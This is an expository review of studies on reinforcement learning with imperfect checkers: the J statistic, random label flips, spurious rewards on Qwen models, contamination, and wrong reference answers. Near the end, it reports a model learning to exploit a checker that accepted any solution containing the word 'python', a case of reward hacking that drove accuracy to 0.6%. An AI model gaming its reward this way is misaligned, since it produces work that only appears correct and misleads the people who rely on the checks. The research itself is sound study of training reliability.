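A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, a coin toss has 0, and a checker that always gives the opposite verdict has −1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites measurements for two real checkers on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct solutions and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.50.

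A correct solution earns an average reward of TPR, and a wrong one earns FPR. If $r^*$ is the reward that a perfect checker would give, the average reward is therefore $\text{FPR} + J r^*$. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to correct for checker errors. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant FPR and leaves the original signal multiplied by $J$.

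If each verdict flips with probability $r$, the checker accepts a share $1-r$ of the correct solutions and $r$ of the wrong ones, so

$$J = (1-r) - r = 1 - 2r$$

Random label flips multiply the correct class's lead in a classifier by a factor $J$. $J$ is 0.8 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.4 at 30%, zero at 50%, and −0.2 at 60%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for the course of training. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's solution to a given problem is wrong. In the simplest version of their analysis, it changes at the rate

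$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything here except $J$ is positive, as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If $J$ is positive, wrong solutions gradually disappear. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, the correct solutions disappear instead. A problem that the model never solves stays unsolved even with a perfect checker, because there is no correct solution to reinforce.

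Any positive $J$ therefore leads to the same final accuracy, and noise only slows training down. Rad and colleagues say that training takes roughly twice as much compute at $J = 0.5$, but their equation gives this figure only when about half of the solutions are wrong. Near the end of training with a perfect checker, almost all rewards are equal, so $\sigma(p)$ is small and dividing by it amplifies the remaining signal. Random flips keep $\sigma(p)$ large, so the signal is amplified less. According to the equation, when 25% of rewards are flipped, reducing the share of wrong solutions from 50% to 10% takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect checker, and reducing it from 50% to 1% takes 4.9 times as long.

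Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python code with noise added to the verdicts. Accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But at $J = 0.3$ the final score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct code and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong code, compared with 20.8 without noise. Training stopped after two passes over the data, so the noisy runs may have had too little time to catch up. The difference between 16.0 and 14.6 also suggests that $J$ alone doesn't determine how fast a model learns.

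Other experiments with random flips have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe one that reversed every verdict on randomly chosen questions. With 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the corresponding $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

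In another experiment, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than two. The way GRPO computes advantages may explain the difference. If all sixteen solutions to a hard problem are wrong and one verdict flips, that solution gets an advantage of 3.9, which pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer. If all sixteen verdicts flip, the rewards are still equal, so the advantages are all zero.

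### Test scores that rose with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already seen a large amount of mathematical text, improved a great deal when a coin toss decided its rewards. A coin toss has a $J$ of zero, so a model trained on it should not improve. The table gives the gains on MATH-500 that they reported for several kinds of reward.

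| The model gets a reward for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching its own most frequent answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Presenting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct answers. Models outside the Qwen family, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, improved little or got worse with such rewards. Even for Qwen, the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's last update.

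One explanation is elicitation, meaning that training drew out skills the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing something like computer code, and Shao and colleagues identified this as one habit from pretraining that random rewards could strengthen. Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a prompt that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. The model's score before training therefore understated what it could do, so a reward could produce a large gain without teaching it much.

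The random advantages average out to zero, so elicitation still needs something to push the model in a useful direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this push to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update from pushing a word's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 before the push stops. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, but clipping still restricts how far it can fall. As a result, random pushes up and down no longer cancel, and the model's existing habits get stronger. If code-like reasoning is both habitual and effective, accuracy goes up.

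The other explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's pretraining data included test problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But a model that had memorised answers should have scored well before training. To explain why scores improved, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training switches the model into a mode in which it recalls those answers.

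Other results suggest that neither clipping nor contamination is enough to explain the gains from spurious rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that clipping with random rewards made the model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone did not improve accuracy. They also argue that spurious rewards can help without contamination. Gupta and Joshi summarise this position as the view that model strength explains the gains, that some models outside the Qwen family also improve, and that the effect of clipping is too small to carry a useful signal.

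*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Neither kind of prompt contained an actual problem, so the difference must have come from what the instruction led the model to write. Two versions of the model from different stages of training also changed by different amounts when given the same solutions and the same random rewards.

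These explanations could all be true for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, because they partly answer different questions. Elicitation and contamination concern what the model already had, which could be a skill or a stored answer, and clipping concerns what pushed the model towards using it. The coin-toss result does show that a rise in the test score is not evidence that a model learned from its rewards, unless researchers also train the same model on random rewards for comparison.

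### Were the wrong answers really wrong?

In March 2026, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenged the apparent evidence that a model can learn almost as well from wrong labels as from correct ones. That evidence was the gain of 24.1 points from wrong answers. Shao and colleagues had taken their wrong labels from the final answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solutions that disagreed with the reference answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the checker had failed to match the right answer because it was written in a different form.

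They then checked the whole collection:

1. They asked GPT-5 Pro to find all the correct answers to each problem, given the problem and its original reference.
2. A program compared each supposedly wrong label with these answers.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed because of differences in format.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of its judgements by hand, added any errors to its instructions, and repeated the process. They found no errors in the last sample of 100, which puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

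A mistake by GPT-5 Pro in the first step could remove a wrong label, but this would only make the collection smaller. The process removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769. That percentage is well below the 40% (eight in 20) that were correct in the first inspection. If the true share was 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample was unusual or some correct labels remain, in which case the experiment understates the harm from wrong ones.

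Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems, when trained on the remaining wrong labels instead of correct ones. The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for format. When Zhu and Kang mixed wrong and correct labels, the average drop in score grew steadily from 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels to 9.8 at 100%. With half of the labels wrong, five modified versions of the training algorithm still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels.

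The model trained on wrong labels still did better than the untrained one when each got a single attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each got several. The wrong labels were answers the model had given before, so it earned rewards easily. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, and it settled on its existing answers instead of exploring others.

Zhu and Kang call the earlier evidence for robustness invalid, which goes too far. Training on wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered performance by 5.0 points in the original experiment and by 9.0 in theirs. This is a substantial correction, although the two studies also used different training settings. It does not affect the coin-toss result, because random rewards use no reference answers and so cannot include correct ones by accident.

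Zhu and Kang also tested human labeling mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and corrected the 372 whose reference queries were wrong. Across five larger models, training on the original labels gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. They measured accuracy on a separately corrected test set, so errors in the test labels probably don't account for the difference. These results are more useful than those from artificial errors for deciding whether to pay for better labels, though they cover only one task.

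### Why a wrong reference is not a random flip

The $J$ analysis assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether a solution is correct. A wrong reference answer breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, where the reference answer is 15, the checker rejects all four correct solutions and accepts three of the four wrong ones, so $J$ for this problem is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

Suppose 30% of the training problems have wrong references like this one, and the rest have correct references and a perfect checker. The average $J$ is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.475, the same as if about 26% of the verdicts were flipped at random. But random flips leave $J$ at 0.475 on every problem, so further training should improve all of them. With wrong references, further training on the mislabelled problems makes the answer 15 increasingly likely. Only what the model learns from the other problems can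 counteract this, and the analysis omits that effect because it treats each problem separately.

The analysis can also be too pessimistic. When every reference is wrong, $J$ is zero or negative on every problem, so the analysis predicts that the model will get worse. Yet Zhu and Kang's model answered more problems correctly on its first attempt than it had before training. A solution with a wrong final answer can still have the right format and contain mostly sound reasoning, and training reinforces these along with the error.

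Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* This is close to the worst choice for a single problem, because the model is more likely to be rewarded for it than for any other wrong answer. They trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and puzzles about graphs, usually with 2,048 problems that the model could solve sometimes but not always.

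With up to 30% of the references replaced, test scores stayed close to those with correct references in most settings. Qwen kept its gains on maths and science even at 70%. Llama on maths and science, and Qwen on the graph puzzles, got worse at 50% and above. The conflict with Zhu and Kang is limited, since they also found losses of only a few points when most of the labels were correct. Some replacements may also have been right, because an answer that a model keeps giving may well be a correct one that the checker fails to recognise.

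Llama's training rewards on maths were almost the same whatever the share of wrong reference answers, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues found that many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests memorisation. They then pretrained a small Llama model further on mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions. This version improved during reinforcement learning with 70% of the reference answers wrong, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not. A model's tolerance for wrong labels therefore seems to depend heavily on what it has learned before reinforcement learning, as it did in fine-tuning.

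### Wrong answers the model can and cannot produce

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference active if the model sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. In the earlier example, 15 is active and 4,711 is inactive.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. For inactive errors, they replaced references with text that the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers from the model's current solutions and updated them during training, because the model might stop producing a fixed wrong answer. The table shows the average score on six maths tests. The model scored 24.8 before training.

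| Share of wrong references | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

An inactive error mostly wastes a problem. With 90% inactive errors, the model had about 80 usable problems left and still gained 11.4 points, whereas with 90% active errors it scored lower than before training. Between 30% and 70%, maths scores differed by less than two points between the two kinds of error. The difference was larger on three tests of science and general knowledge, where the average score at 50% was 57.2 with inactive errors and 49.1 with active ones.

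In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. A wrong answer that the model gives 1% of the time will appear in about 8% of groups of eight solutions. Rare matches may do disproportionate harm, because a single match in a group gets a very large advantage. This could be why Zhu and Kang's model fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level when every reference was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. The model would seldom match such a reference, but when it did, it was usually rewarded for a wrong answer.

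Yang, Zhu and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the mislabelled training problems. Early in training, the share of these problems where the model's most frequent answer was correct rose about as fast as it did for correctly labelled problems. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind. The small models that memorised wrong sums had also learned the general skill before the exceptions.

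The researchers used this to repair labels during training. If the model's most frequent answer to a problem stays the same and becomes more common over time, that answer replaces the reference answer. With half of the reference answers wrong, the repair raised the average maths score from 35.5 to 41.9 for active errors and from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive ones.

### Resolved and open disagreements

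Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the apparent contradictions come from comparing different kinds of error. The claim that an imperfect checker is good enough is based mainly on random flips, whereas evidence that noisy data is destructive comes from wrong reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes. In one experiment, training seemed to collapse when half of the verdicts were reversed. Gupta and Joshi interpret this as a failure to learn, which the analysis predicts at $J = 0$.

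They also reconcile the prediction that random noise only slows training with an experiment in which noise lowered accuracy by up to 30.7 points. That experiment had a fixed length and penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. With such a penalty, training settles at a balance that depends on $J$, so a longer run might not recover the lost accuracy.

The same distinction explains why a correction can work in one study and fail in another. If the flip rates are known, Cai and colleagues can rescale the rewards to make their average correct. At a flip rate of 30%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.75 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.75, so a correct solution earns 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 on average. They also have a related method that needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct solutions. Zhu and Kang tried this second method on wrong references and supplied the true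 error rates, but it did not help consistently, because the algorithm can't identify the wrong references from the error rates alone.

A low error rate can also be misleading if the model can learn to trigger the error. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted any solution containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. The error was rare at first, so $J$ started high, but $J$ fell as the model learned to use the word. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

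Researchers still disagree about what causes the gains from random rewards, because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. They also disagree about whether to choose a checker that rarely accepts wrong solutions or one with the highest $J$. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model. Contamination casts doubt on every result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.
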